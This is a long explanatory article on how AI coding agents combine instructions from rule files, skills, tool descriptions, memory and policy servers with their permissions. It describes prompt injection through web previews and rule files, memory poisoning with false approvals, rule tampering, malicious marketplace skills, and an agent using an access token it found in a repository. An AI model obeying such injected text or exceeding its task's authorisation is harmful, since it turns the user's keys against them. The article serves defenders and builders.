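# How AI agents combine outside instructions with their own permissions

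## What happens when outside instructions meet an agent's permissions

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose its next action. It usually acts through accounts and keys that belong to someone else. The user is rarely its only source of instructions. Software projects keep files of working rules for agents, companies serve policy text over the network, and users install folders of instructions for particular kinds of work. The author of such a text may have no right to open a company's files or send its mail, but an agent working for that company often can do both. Much of agent security concerns what happens when an agent follows one party's instructions using another party's permissions.

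### A coding agent and a rule file from outside

Suppose a developer at an online shop uses a coding agent. The agent can read and change the repository (the folder that holds the shop's code and its history), run commands, send mail from the shop's address, and deploy new versions of the shop, which makes them live. The repository includes a rule file, AGENTS.md, written by someone who contributes code but does not work for the shop. One of its rules is to deploy every repair once the tests pass. The developer asks the agent to repair a failing test and does not mention deployment.

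Around the model runs an ordinary program, the harness, which builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and decides which of them may run. When a session begins, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes, the agent detects any AGENTS.md file in the project directory, adds the contents to its prompt and keeps them there for the whole loop. The contributor's line and the developer's request now sit in the same context, the text that the model reads before it produces its next step. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write that step as

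$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p,\ Tr_{t-1},\ M_t)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $p$ the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ the record of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ whatever the agent keeps in memory across sessions. The wavy sign means the model draws the action $a_t$ from a probability distribution, so the same text can lead to different actions on different runs. This formula has no separate symbol for a rule file. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) gives it one, $r$, alongside the system prompt, the user's prompt and optional material such as documentation, but the agent still receives all four as one composite input.

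The output is a tool call, a structured request to do something such as deploy the newest version to the live server. The harness compares the call with its settings and either runs it or refuses. Nothing happens to the shop until the call runs. A permission is an action that the enforcing software will let the agent carry out. The vocabulary goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing, and a principal as the entity that receives authorisations and is accountable for their use. Its glossary treats granting and authorising as the same act. For agents, it is useful to distinguish permission from authorisation, which is a principal's decision that a given action may happen for a given task, because a permission usually lasts longer than the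 task. The shop's agent has permission to deploy all year round, but the developer authorised only one test repair.

### What a rule file can and cannot do

The contributor's line does not give the agent the ability to deploy. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md (Claude Code's own rule file) shape what the model tries but don't change what the harness allows. Anthropic also says that when the model requests a tool, the harness runs the call through a series of checks, and an explicit rule against an action applies even if an earlier check returned "allow". If the firm had denied deployment in its permission rules, the contributor's line could lead the model to request a deployment, but the harness would refuse it and the shop would not change.

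An instruction that forbids deployment likewise doesn't remove an agent's permission to deploy. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites surveys that count over 2,300 such files across 1,925 repositories. It points out that the files have no fixed format and no built-in confirmation that the agent followed them, so a missed instruction may go unnoticed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that teams nevertheless rely on these files as a control. It tested four coding agents in a closed container with their permission prompts off, sometimes with a 278-word rule file and sometimes without. The agents seldom tried to cross the test's boundaries. With a gate in place, they tried in 5 of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it. That is far too few attempts to show whether rule files restrain agents, and an error in the run script also meant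 that the gate was not applied equally across the arms of the test.

### Three routes from a text to an effect

The contributor's line may still lead to a live deployment, most simply when the agent already has permission to deploy. The model reads the line and issues a deploy call, the harness confirms that deployment is permitted, and the new version goes out. Every check passes because the checks cover only the agent's permissions, not who suggested the action.

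Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured this route with web pages instead of rule files. They asked an agent to summarise a page whose automatically fetched preview carried hidden instructions to send private data to an outside address. Across 480 runs, the probability that the agent sent the data was about 0.89. Because the agent's answer read like a normal summary, checks that looked only at the answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent ran on a small open model (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters), and they had placed the secret data directly in its context, so the rate is weak evidence about larger products. The mechanism still applies to those products, because the agent used its ordinary web-request tool and didn't have to break into anything.

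An agent can also have more permissions than its owner realizes. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one of the four agents, OpenCode, found an access token in the repository and used it in all five runs that had no rule file. Such a token gives an agent all the access it grants, and a rule can direct how the agent uses that access too.

Outside text can also change the model's judgement of what is allowed. Suppose the firm requires the release manager's approval before any deployment, but states this policy only in the model's instructions, while the harness permits deployment at any time. If the contributor's file falsely states that the release manager has approved all repairs this month, the model may conclude that the requirement has been met. The model already had permission to deploy, and its false belief about authorisation removes the last check on using it. Siu and colleagues call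 this pattern memory poisoning. In their example, a malicious document leaves a note in the agent's memory that a user, Alice, has temporary administrator rights. When Alice later asks for a database, the agent acts as though she could access it, although the system's real permissions table has no such entry.

A note like this need not contain a command. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an adversary can distort an agent's beliefs without issuing explicit instructions, and the agent then plans sensibly on fabricated evidence. A filter that looks for commands in incoming text is likely to miss a false report of an approval. How a model weighs such a claim depends on its training and its input format. Whether the claim matters depends on the surrounding system. If the deployment service looked up the approval in the release manager's own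 records, the sentence in the file would have no effect.

The remaining route bypasses the model's judgement by changing the settings that the harness enforces. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) distinguishes a repository's rule and guidance files, which give agents natural-language instructions, from its configuration files, which switch settings on and off. Both can arrive in the same contribution and look equally harmless in a list of changed files. However, a program applies the configuration exactly as written, whereas a model may or may not follow the instructions.

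In February 2026, the security firm Check Point Research disclosed two vulnerabilities in Claude Code. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the first let settings in a malicious repository run commands on the user's machine before any dialog asked whether to trust the repository, and start the attacker's tool servers without approval. The second let project settings redirect the agent's traffic, including login tokens, to an attacker's server before the user saw a notice. Later versions fixed both. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* considers the exposure a recurring one because all current harnesses keep their configuration in files, but says a single product can fix it by asking for explicit confirmation before applying repository settings. If an agent is allowed to write to its own settings file, a rule in plain language can lead it to loosen the settings itself, which creates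 the same exposure more slowly.

Text can grant an agent permissions if the harness parses it, but not if only the model reads it, so a builder has to know which files the harness parses.

### The confused deputy

The direct route, in which a program uses its own permissions to carry out someone else's request, had a name long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file of its own, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler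 had permission, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy then has trouble identifying which part was at fault. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone added the licence. Checking for the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files in the directory unprotected, while banning writes to the whole directory would block people who were entitled to write there. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two sources of authority.

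Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to the object named on it. The customer gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler uses that ticket to write the output and its own ticket to write the statistics. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file can't direct the output there.

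Security writers call the compiler's problem ambient authority, meaning permissions that apply to everything a program does simply because it is running, without the program selecting them for a particular request. Hardy's note does not use the phrase, but the unsigned notes in Agent Communications Vault's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* apply it to the compiler's licence, which it describes exactly. It also describes the shop's agent, which uses the same keys for every tool call in the session. A deploy call looks the same at the server whether it began with the contributor's line or with the developer.

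Confused-deputy problems are nonetheless harder to fix in an agent than in a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons: the agent's decision depends on the prompt and on chance, the chain of authority runs through people, operators, programs and sub-agents, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit call. In the paper's example, a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential, confirms the caller's identity and makes the payment, with no way to detect that the request originated in an email.

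Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Mistakes then do less harm, and privileged programs have fewer chances to interact, so anyone investigating a misuse has fewer programs to inspect. The principle also limits the damage a confused deputy can do. To repair a test, the shop's agent needs to read and write files and run commands. It doesn't need mail or deployment access, and if the harness withholds both for this task, the agent can't follow the contributor's line about going live. *Aletheia* (2026) applies the principle to coding agents with a test of whether the task requires the permissions requested in a repository's rules.

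Least privilege does not remove the confusion, however. Hardy warns that anyone who tries to solve the problem without capabilities must remember to protect the statistics file too. The compiler needs to write to that file, so even if it were licensed to write to nothing else, a customer could name the file and have it overwritten. The agent likewise needs write access to the repository to make any repair, and a bad rule can misdirect that access.

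### One term, two meanings

Siu and colleagues give the confused deputy a formal condition. They describe a system's permissions as a set $R$ of pairs, where $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. An authenticated user starts a task, and the agent takes an action that reaches some target. The agent is a confused deputy when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

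that is, when the agent may reach the target and the user who asked may not. Their example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary: the employee has no access to the personnel database, the agent has it for administrative work, and the agent obliges. Hardy's story satisfies the condition line by line, with the customer as the user and the billing file as the target. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps close to this sense for a pair of agents, one of which lacks a permission and asks the other, which has it.

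The shop's deployment does not meet the condition. The developer started the task and has permission to deploy. The contributor lacks that permission, but never logged in or asked for anything. Many authors would still call it a confused deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term for an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns toward an attacker's goal. *DelegateGuard* (2026) says the old problem now arrives through content the agent had to read, and Xu and colleagues cite Hardy in the same broad sense. Lan and colleagues are the most careful about the change. They write that in the classical case it is unclear which principal the deputy serves, while in theirs it is unclear what the principal intended.

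A safeguard that compares the agent's permissions with those of the user who asked will stop the salary request but allow the unwanted deployment, because that user is entitled to deploy. Anyone evaluating a product that claims to prevent confused-deputy attacks therefore needs to know which kind it prevents.

### Injection, tampering and honest rules

Three failures can lead the shop's agent to the same bad action. In prompt injection, the model treats text from a source without authority as an instruction. Suppose the contributor's file is still only part of a proposed change. The developer asks the agent to review that change, and the harness loads the file along with the rest. If the agent then mails the customer list to an address in the file, it has followed instructions from someone who had no authority to give them.

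Later work cites *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, for the indirect form of this attack, in which the text comes from outside material and not from the user. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) and *Silent Egress* both cite it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan and colleagues describe its subject as adversarial instructions in any external data that the user explicitly retrieves. They treat the web previews they study as a special case because the user never asked for the preview. Xu and colleagues credit the 2023 paper with the point that, once an application has tools, a manipulated prompt causes wrong actions instead of wrong text.

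Researchers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. Siu and colleagues object to an earlier definition that counts any prompt inside a data input, because it would include a recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F. Their definition requires both that the instruction came from a source the system has not authenticated and that the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. Under this definition, a stranger's rule about mailing out customer data is an attack, but one about indentation is not.

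Their formula for a secure action conflicts with one of their own examples, and the same conflict arises with rule files. In the example, a recipe page names which payment card to use, and they class this as a violation even though paying by card serves the order. Yet their full formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the objective, so it would accept the card. A realistic rule file could raise the same problem by naming a deployment key. Their verdict on the recipe page is the better guide for builders. Outside text may inform how the agent does a task, but the choice among privileged resources belongs to a principal. Their formula also requires a reliable way to judge whether an action serves the objective, and they list building one as an open problem.

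Rule tampering is an unauthorised change to a rule that the agent or the harness rightly trusts. In this case, the firm has read the contributor's file, approved it and made it part of the project. Weeks later, someone uses a stolen account to change the line that names the deployment server, and the next repair goes to a machine that the attacker controls. Even a model that ignored every instruction from strangers would follow the altered line, because the file is trusted and nothing in the context shows that it has changed.

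The last kind of failure needs no attacker. The contributor's approved file requires full logging during tests so that failures are easy to trace, and the firm's own rules require the agent to mail the test log to an outside supplier after each repair. Each rule is sensible, but full logs at this firm include the database password, so an agent that follows both rules sends the password to the supplier. Siu and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later opens that repository to every user of the machine. They concede that their own properties, which test whether each action serves the task, do not catch it. Well-meant rules can also contradict each other. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported unexpected failures in internal use of a long-running model. In one of them, as the blogger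 thezvi relates in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the user wanted results posted only to Slack, the project's instructions called for a public pull request, and the model followed the project's instructions.

These failures can overlap. In *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, the attacker inserts text into an otherwise benign rule file so that the agent's code imports a malicious software package instead of the one the task needs. This is injection because the inserted text comes from someone without authority, but it is also tampering because it changes a file that has authority. The two classifications suggest different defences. Comparing the file with its approved version would expose the change, while a filter that inspects only web pages and incoming mail would miss it.

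One failure can also make another possible. For example, an agent with write access might read a web page and follow an instruction there to add a line to AGENTS.md. The next session loads that line as a trusted project rule, so the injection has led to tampering with the agent's instructions. Similarly, an attacker who knows that a firm already mails its logs out might add only a request for full logging. A reviewer who reads that line alone will find nothing wrong with it, because the harm comes from the firm's own rule about mailing logs.

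### What "authority composition" refers to

Some authors discuss problems of this kind as authority composition, a term without a settled definition. The sense that fits the shop example is how instructions from several sources and the agent's permissions combine to determine what the agent does. Other work uses this term, or a similar one, more narrowly. Sempf (2026), in *Authority Graph Formalisation*, a practitioner's newsletter, means the joining of separate domains of authority by contracts agreed in advance. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds rules for delegation to a system's existing authorisation policies, because agents discover and call one another while running and no designer can list the combinations beforehand. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the system conservatively combines the judgements of three separate checks (the agent's access rights, its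 owner's rules and the target site's description of the action). *AuthorityLens* (2026) examines which groups of principals can together bring about a given outcome, and measures this for 599 outcomes in 13 configurations of three coding agents.

*SARC* (2026) uses the exact phrase as a section heading, where it means combining the consent of several principals. An all-of rule requires authority from every relevant principal for an action, while an any-of rule requires it from only one. *SARC* warns against systems that default to an any-of rule that nobody chose. At the shop, that default would let the developer authorize a deployment without the knowledge of the release manager, whose approval the firm requires.

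## Listing the sources of rules and the permissions they can reach

Anyone who builds or judges an agent needs an inventory with two columns. The first lists every channel through which standing instructions enter the context, and notes who can write to it, when it loads and whether the user sees it. The usual channels are rule files, skills, tool descriptions, the agent's memory, documents that any of these link to, and servers that supply policy text. The second column lists every permission active while the model can read those instructions. If asked which rules the agent follows, the shop's developer would probably name only AGENTS.md and leave out most of the inventory.

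### How coding agents load rule files

Product documentation may cover some of the channels, but the prompts a harness sends are better evidence. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) routed the traffic of eight widely used coding agents through a proxy to read each prompt sent to the model. They also read the source code where vendors published it and reverse-engineered some of the rest. The paper calls the products A1 to A8 because the vendors were still dealing with the flaws the researchers had reported.

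All eight agents kept rule files inside the workspace (the project folder open in the editor) and automatically added the files' text to the prompt. Anyone who can change the project folder can therefore write standing instructions for the agent, and only A1 tells the user when these instructions load.

The agents also took in other text from the workspace. A1, A2 and A4 added the contents of any file the user was viewing, whereas the others read files through a tool that needed the user's approval. A1, A3 and A8 always included a listing of the folder and its subfolders, so an instruction in a file name can reach them even if nobody opens the file.

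Seven of the eight could also bring in web content through a search, fetch, browser or Git tool, and they showed the user when they did. Rule files usually did not appear on the screen, even though they had more influence on the agent than web pages, which nobody expects it to obey.

These results describe unnamed versions from 2025, so readers can't use them to look up a current product. But a builder can still apply the method by putting the same kind of proxy in front of an agent, starting a session, and listing every block of text that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

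### How a skill loads

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name and a description followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts and reference files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how these parts load in stages, so an agent can have many skills without filling its context.

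At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, so even a skill the agent never uses adds a sentence or two to every session. When a request arrives, the model compares it with these descriptions, which the skills' authors wrote, and decides which skill is relevant. No program checks that decision. The agent then reads all of that skill's SKILL.md into its context, usually with a shell command.

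The body may refer to other files, which the agent opens only when the task needs them. It may also include instructions to run a bundled script, in which case only the script's output enters the model's context, not its code. A reviewer who reads everything the model read will therefore miss the code, so the inventory should list the script separately, as a program.

Users mostly see this only when they install a skill. They approve the description and whatever part of SKILL.md they read. That one approval covers later sessions and any action the skill may direct. It also covers later versions, because it is tied to the skill's identity rather than its contents at the time.

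Reading a skill carefully before installing it offers limited protection. *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that skill files can be long and can refer to code or other skill files. A filter that looks for instructions hidden in data doesn't help either, because a skill consists of instructions. The same paper notes that Claude Code keeps skills in a folder inside the project, so a contributor can submit one along with ordinary code.

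### Tool descriptions, memory and linked documents

Agents often use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications discover and call programs on a server. Whoever runs the server writes a description of what each tool does, and the harness passes it to the model. All eight agents in *Takedown* supported MCP, and once a user had connected a server, the agents added its descriptions to the model's context without notifying the user or asking for further approval.

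Only three of the eight agents kept a memory across sessions. A7 stored it inside the workspace, while A2 and A4 stored it outside, where a project's contributors could not edit it directly. Storing memory outside the workspace does not prevent indirect edits. The false note about Alice's administrator rights, for example, came from a document the agent had read.

A linked document needs its own row because it may have a different owner from the file that links to it. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises treating a skill as a software dependency and reading everything it refers to, but warns that fetched content can change after someone decides to trust the skill.

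The security firm AIR staged such a change. According to The Hacker News (2026), it got a skill accepted into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 GitHub stars and advertised the skill on Instagram. The skill contained no setup instructions and told the agent to follow documentation at an outside address that AIR controlled. The scanners AIR tested examined only the submitted files, which were clean. AIR changed the outside page after the check. The firm says the skill reached 26,000 agents. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* treats that number with caution but notes that others have independently demonstrated the blind spot.

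### Rules that arrive from a server

A firm with many agents may keep its rules on a server so that it doesn't have to edit a file in every project when a policy changes. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-meant design of this kind, modelled on how employees consult company rules before they act.

An MCP server stores the rules in four layers: rules for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent, and for special situations. Before each call to the model, a small program sends the server the agent's identity, the workflow, and the current circumstances. The server returns the rules that apply, and the program adds them to the start of the system prompt with an instruction to check every consequential action against them. The model must then proceed, correct its plan, or escalate the decision to a person, and the server logs the model's reasoning.

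Bandara and colleagues tested this on a supermarket supply chain, with four scenarios of ten runs each, and the agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. The check added about 0.65 seconds per action. The agents escalated in 19 of the 20 runs that called for it, and never did so unnecessarily. In the run they missed, the agent failed to refer a $45,000 purchase order to a manager, although the rules set the limit at $10,000. The test lends little support to the researchers' claim that rules built into an agent's reasoning produce more robust compliance than outside enforcement, because it covered a single workflow and did not include an outside enforcer for comparison.

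A builder who copies this design has to trust everyone who can edit the stored rules, because edits take effect without redeploying the agents. The builder also has to trust the reports about current circumstances. For example, one rule sends every supplier substitution to a person, but it loads only while a disruption signal is on, so whoever controls that signal can switch the rule off without editing its text. The program that assembles the prompt must insert the right rules, and the model must then follow them. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that their design has no dedicated protection against tampering, and they recommend adding a deterministic enforcement layer where an application can't tolerate variation between runs. The builder also has to decide what the agent does when the server doesn't respond.

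### The permissions that each channel can reach

Like a rule file, a skill uses the permissions of the agent that hosts it (*TRUSS*, 2026), so the second column depends on where the agent runs. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox (an environment closed off from the rest of the machine) on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, unless the user turns on Claude Code's isolation modes.

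A skill's own statement of what it does is a poor guide to this column. Let $A$ be the set of actions available to the agent and $D$ the subset that the skill declares in its description and optional fields. A builder who copies the declaration into the inventory leaves out

$$A \setminus D,$$

the actions that the agent can take and the skill never mentioned. The format does include a field, allowed-tools, in which an author can name the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not say what a harness must do with it. Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents does not read it.

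Default settings varied widely among the eight agents in *Takedown*. Six asked the user before running a terminal command, A3 let the model decide whether to ask, and A7 did not ask. A2, A4 and A7 could read files outside the workspace without approval, and A4 could also write there. Nearly all the agents with file tools mishandled symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, so a link inside the project could lead the agent to files outside it.

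Some permissions come from software that the user installed for another reason. In A1, the developer of an editor extension decides whether the agent needs approval to use the extension's tools. Lee and colleagues examined the ten most-installed VS Code extensions that offer such tools, and seven required no approval. Starting from web content, they combined gaps like these to run arbitrary commands through five of the eight agents and extract files from anywhere on the machine through four, all without user approval. They reported 15 flaws. By the time the paper was written, vendors had fixed two, both with public vulnerability numbers, and regarded some further findings as intended behaviour.

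Because a rule file stays in the agent's context, the builder needs to include in this column every permission active at any point in the session, not just those active at its start. If the developer gives standing approval for a deployment command at noon, the agent can use that approval to follow a line it read at nine.

### What surveys of skills and tool servers count

Each third-party skill or server adds an entry to the list, written by someone the firm does not know. Published figures for the share that are dangerous range from under 1% to more than half, largely because the studies count different things.

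Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, then analysed the remaining 31,132 with a tool that combines fixed code checks with a language model. The tool found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1% of these 31,132 skills, though later papers sometimes apply the percentage to all 42,447. On a sample the researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the tool's positive results were correct, and it found 82.5% of the true cases.

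The researchers define vulnerability broadly, to include deliberate malice, careless code and risky patterns that may harm no one, and they say their method can't reliably tell these apart. A script that steals passwords counts as vulnerable, as does one that installs a software package without specifying an exact version. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate security-testing tools do what attackers do. But the study may also undercount malicious skills, since marketplaces and users had probably removed some before the researchers collected their sample.

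A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched the same two marketplaces for skills they could confirm were malicious. They used pattern checks and a language model to narrow 98,380 skills to 4,287 suspicious ones. They then ran each suspicious skill in a closed container with fake credentials, recorded what it did, and found warning signs in 762 cases. Two of the researchers reviewed those cases by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380. One actor had made more than half of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

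That number is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each container after 60 seconds, so an attack that waits longer has a good chance of escaping detection. The sample also excluded private and company-internal skills. The threat has grown since January 2026. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that a campaign that February compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, and that another in July reached more than 1.7 million installations. Surveys that count skills give a popular skill the same weight as one that nobody has installed.

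A "flagged" skill is one that a scanner has marked, and scanners seldom agree. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 listings for OpenClaw, an agent platform with its own skill registry. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 listings, but all three agreed on only 446. Most flags meant "suspicious". The scanner based on a language model gave that label 22,862 times and "malicious" once. *Context Matters* (2026), by contrast, counts a skill as malicious if any one of five scanners flags it, which classifies 19.29% of skills as malicious, though all five scanners agreed on only 33.

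*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined why scanners raise false alarms. Among alarms about the wording of instructions, 45% concerned text that served the skill's intended task, and 40% came from chance matches with words such as "system" or "policy". Scanners also flagged skills that follow downloaded rules. The paper classes these alarms as false positives because an attacker could manipulate such a skill through outside content even if its author isn't malicious. The skill should still have an extra row in the inventory.

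Other studies measure this exposure directly. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) installed 633 real skills on the agents that could run them, and 743 of 2,963 test runs (25.1%) followed a path an attacker could exploit. Small edits turned 15 of the skills into complete attacks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites a count by Air Security, the firm behind the Instagram test, in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills (12.5%) refer to untrusted outside instructions. Another vendor, PromptArmor, found that 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills reach an outside source, but it counted any web address or software package as a source. Both vendors sell or promote security services, and neither percentage measures how many of the outside sources are hostile.

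The security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 software components, including skills and MCP servers, between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It found prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills it had flagged. Because these shares cover only flagged components, they can't be used to estimate how common bad servers are. Ox's findings about control are more useful for an inventory. It could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, and 67% ran on the publisher's own machines, where customers can't check the code. And 82% were malicious in the first version Ox saw, so comparing a server with its earlier version would not have exposed them.

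A builder can use the rate of confirmed malice to estimate how often a stranger's skill is deliberately harmful, vulnerability rates to estimate how much repair and review to expect, and exposure counts to see how many skills come with further documents.

### The shop's inventory

Suppose the shop's agent also has a skill from a public marketplace for writing release notes, and a connection to a tool server run by the supplier that receives the test logs. The shop's IT staff maintain a policy server, the agent keeps a memory, and AGENTS.md links to a style guide on the contributor's website. The agent still has its four permissions: to change the repository, run commands, send mail and deploy.

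| Channel | Who can write to it | When it loads | What the developer sees | Permissions in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | The contributor, anyone else who can change the repository, and the agent | At the start of each session | Usually no notice | All four |
| Release-notes skill: text | Its author and whoever controls its repository | Name and description at the start, the rest when the model selects it | The description at installation | All four |
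| Release-notes skill: script | The same people | When the skill's text calls for it | Perhaps the command, but not the code | Whatever the developer's account can do |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier | When the harness connects to the server | Nothing after installation | All four, plus the supplier's tools |
| Memory | The agent, on the basis of anything it has read | In later sessions | Depends on the harness | All four |
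| Style guide | The owner of the website, at any time | When the agent follows the link | Often a notice of the fetch | All four |
| Policy server | IT staff and anyone with their login details | Before each call to the model | Nothing, unless the harness displays it | All four |

Three parties outside the firm can add rules to this list, and a developer who reviewed only AGENTS.md would check one of its seven sources. The permissions in the last column are nearly the same for every source because the agent uses the same keys throughout. Removing the link to the style guide would eliminate one source, while withholding mail and deployment permissions during a test repair would reduce what six sources can reach.

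The exception is the script, which runs as a program under the developer's account. If a deployment key is stored on the developer's machine, the script can use it even when the harness has removed the agent's deploy tool. The inventory therefore has to include the keys on that machine as well as the harness's list of tools.

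## Deciding which text counts as an instruction

The shop's inventory has seven channels, and the model reads them all as one continuous text. The builder has to decide which channels may direct the agent, and the model has to apply that decision while it works. Companies that train models have tried to solve this problem more generally by teaching the model to rank its sources.

### The instruction hierarchy

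Each message a chat model receives has a role. It can be a system message from whoever runs the service, a user message, or the output of a tool. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Eric Wallace and five colleagues, 2024) proposed that models should learn to rank instructions by role. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the system message over the user message, and the user message over a tool's output. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a lower-ranked instruction overrides a higher-ranked one both when a user talks a model out of its safety rules and when a web page takes over an agent, though the two attacks seem unrelated.

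OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has since worked out the idea in detail. The October 2025 edition has five levels of authority. Root rules come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that the context can override. "Developer" here means the company that built the application, so the shop's developer, who types requests into a coding agent, counts as a user.

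Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, and quoted text or images inside any other message have no authority. The model is supposed to gather candidate instructions from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and to give each the authority level of the message that contains it. It should then drop any candidate that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. Text in a tool output is not a candidate "unless an applicable higher-level instruction delegates authority to it". The August 2026 changes to the Spec described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not concern this ranking.

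Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies less on fixed procedure. It sets only a few absolute prohibitions, and Anthropic otherwise wants its model to understand a situation well enough to construct the rules itself. The constitution names three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the users. The contributor who wrote the shop's AGENTS.md is none of these. If only principals can direct the model, his file binds the agent only as far as the shop or its developer has adopted it.

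Both documents describe aims. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how closely the models follow it.

### Why a rule file is the hard case

An agent should follow the user's request but never instructions in an invoice it finds in an inbox. A rule file resembles both. Like the invoice, it may come from a third party and reaches the model through software, but the shop keeps it in the project so that the agent will follow it.

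Under the Model Spec, the file's rank depends on where the harness puts it, because the application, not the model, sets each message's role. If the agent opens AGENTS.md with a file-reading tool, the text arrives as tool output and has no authority of its own. If the harness pastes the text unquoted into the user's message, every line ranks equally with the developer's request. If the harness adds it to the message that holds the product's own instructions, the contributor's line about deployment outranks the developer's request. A programmer who chose the location for convenience has therefore decided how much authority the shop gives the contributor, probably without the shop knowing.

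Delegation is a more deliberate way to give the file authority. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes supplying content for a task from delegating authority over it. For instance, a system message may require the agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decisions then have authority even though they arrive as tool output, but a document that arrives the same way and merely claims to contain such a decision has none.

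A permission checker handles one kind of question, whereas a rule file can cover anything. If the shop's developer tells the agent to follow the conventions in AGENTS.md, he is thinking of indentation and test commands, but the same list includes a line about deployment, written in the same tone. He has given the file authority without saying how far it extends, so the model has to guess.

### A conflict worked by hand

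Zhang and colleagues argue that a handful of roles cannot express the distinctions agents now need, and they cite tiered AGENTS.md files as one example. In their scheme, the harness attaches a privilege number to each instruction, and the model compares the numbers. It should follow as many instructions as possible. When several contradict each other, the lowest number wins, and if two have the same number the later one wins. For a set $C$ of mutually contradictory instructions with distinct privilege numbers $v_i$, the winner is

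$$i^* = \arg\min_{i \in C} v_i$$

Suppose the shop gives its own policy the number 1, the developer's request 2, AGENTS.md 3 and the marketplace skill 4.

| Source | Number | Instruction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's policy | 1 | Indent with four spaces | Wins |
| Developer's request | 2 | Repair the failing test | Stands |
| AGENTS.md | 3 | Indent with tabs | Loses to the firm's policy |
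| AGENTS.md | 3 | Deploy every repair once the tests pass | Stands |
| Release-notes skill | 4 | Indent with two spaces | Loses to the firm's policy |

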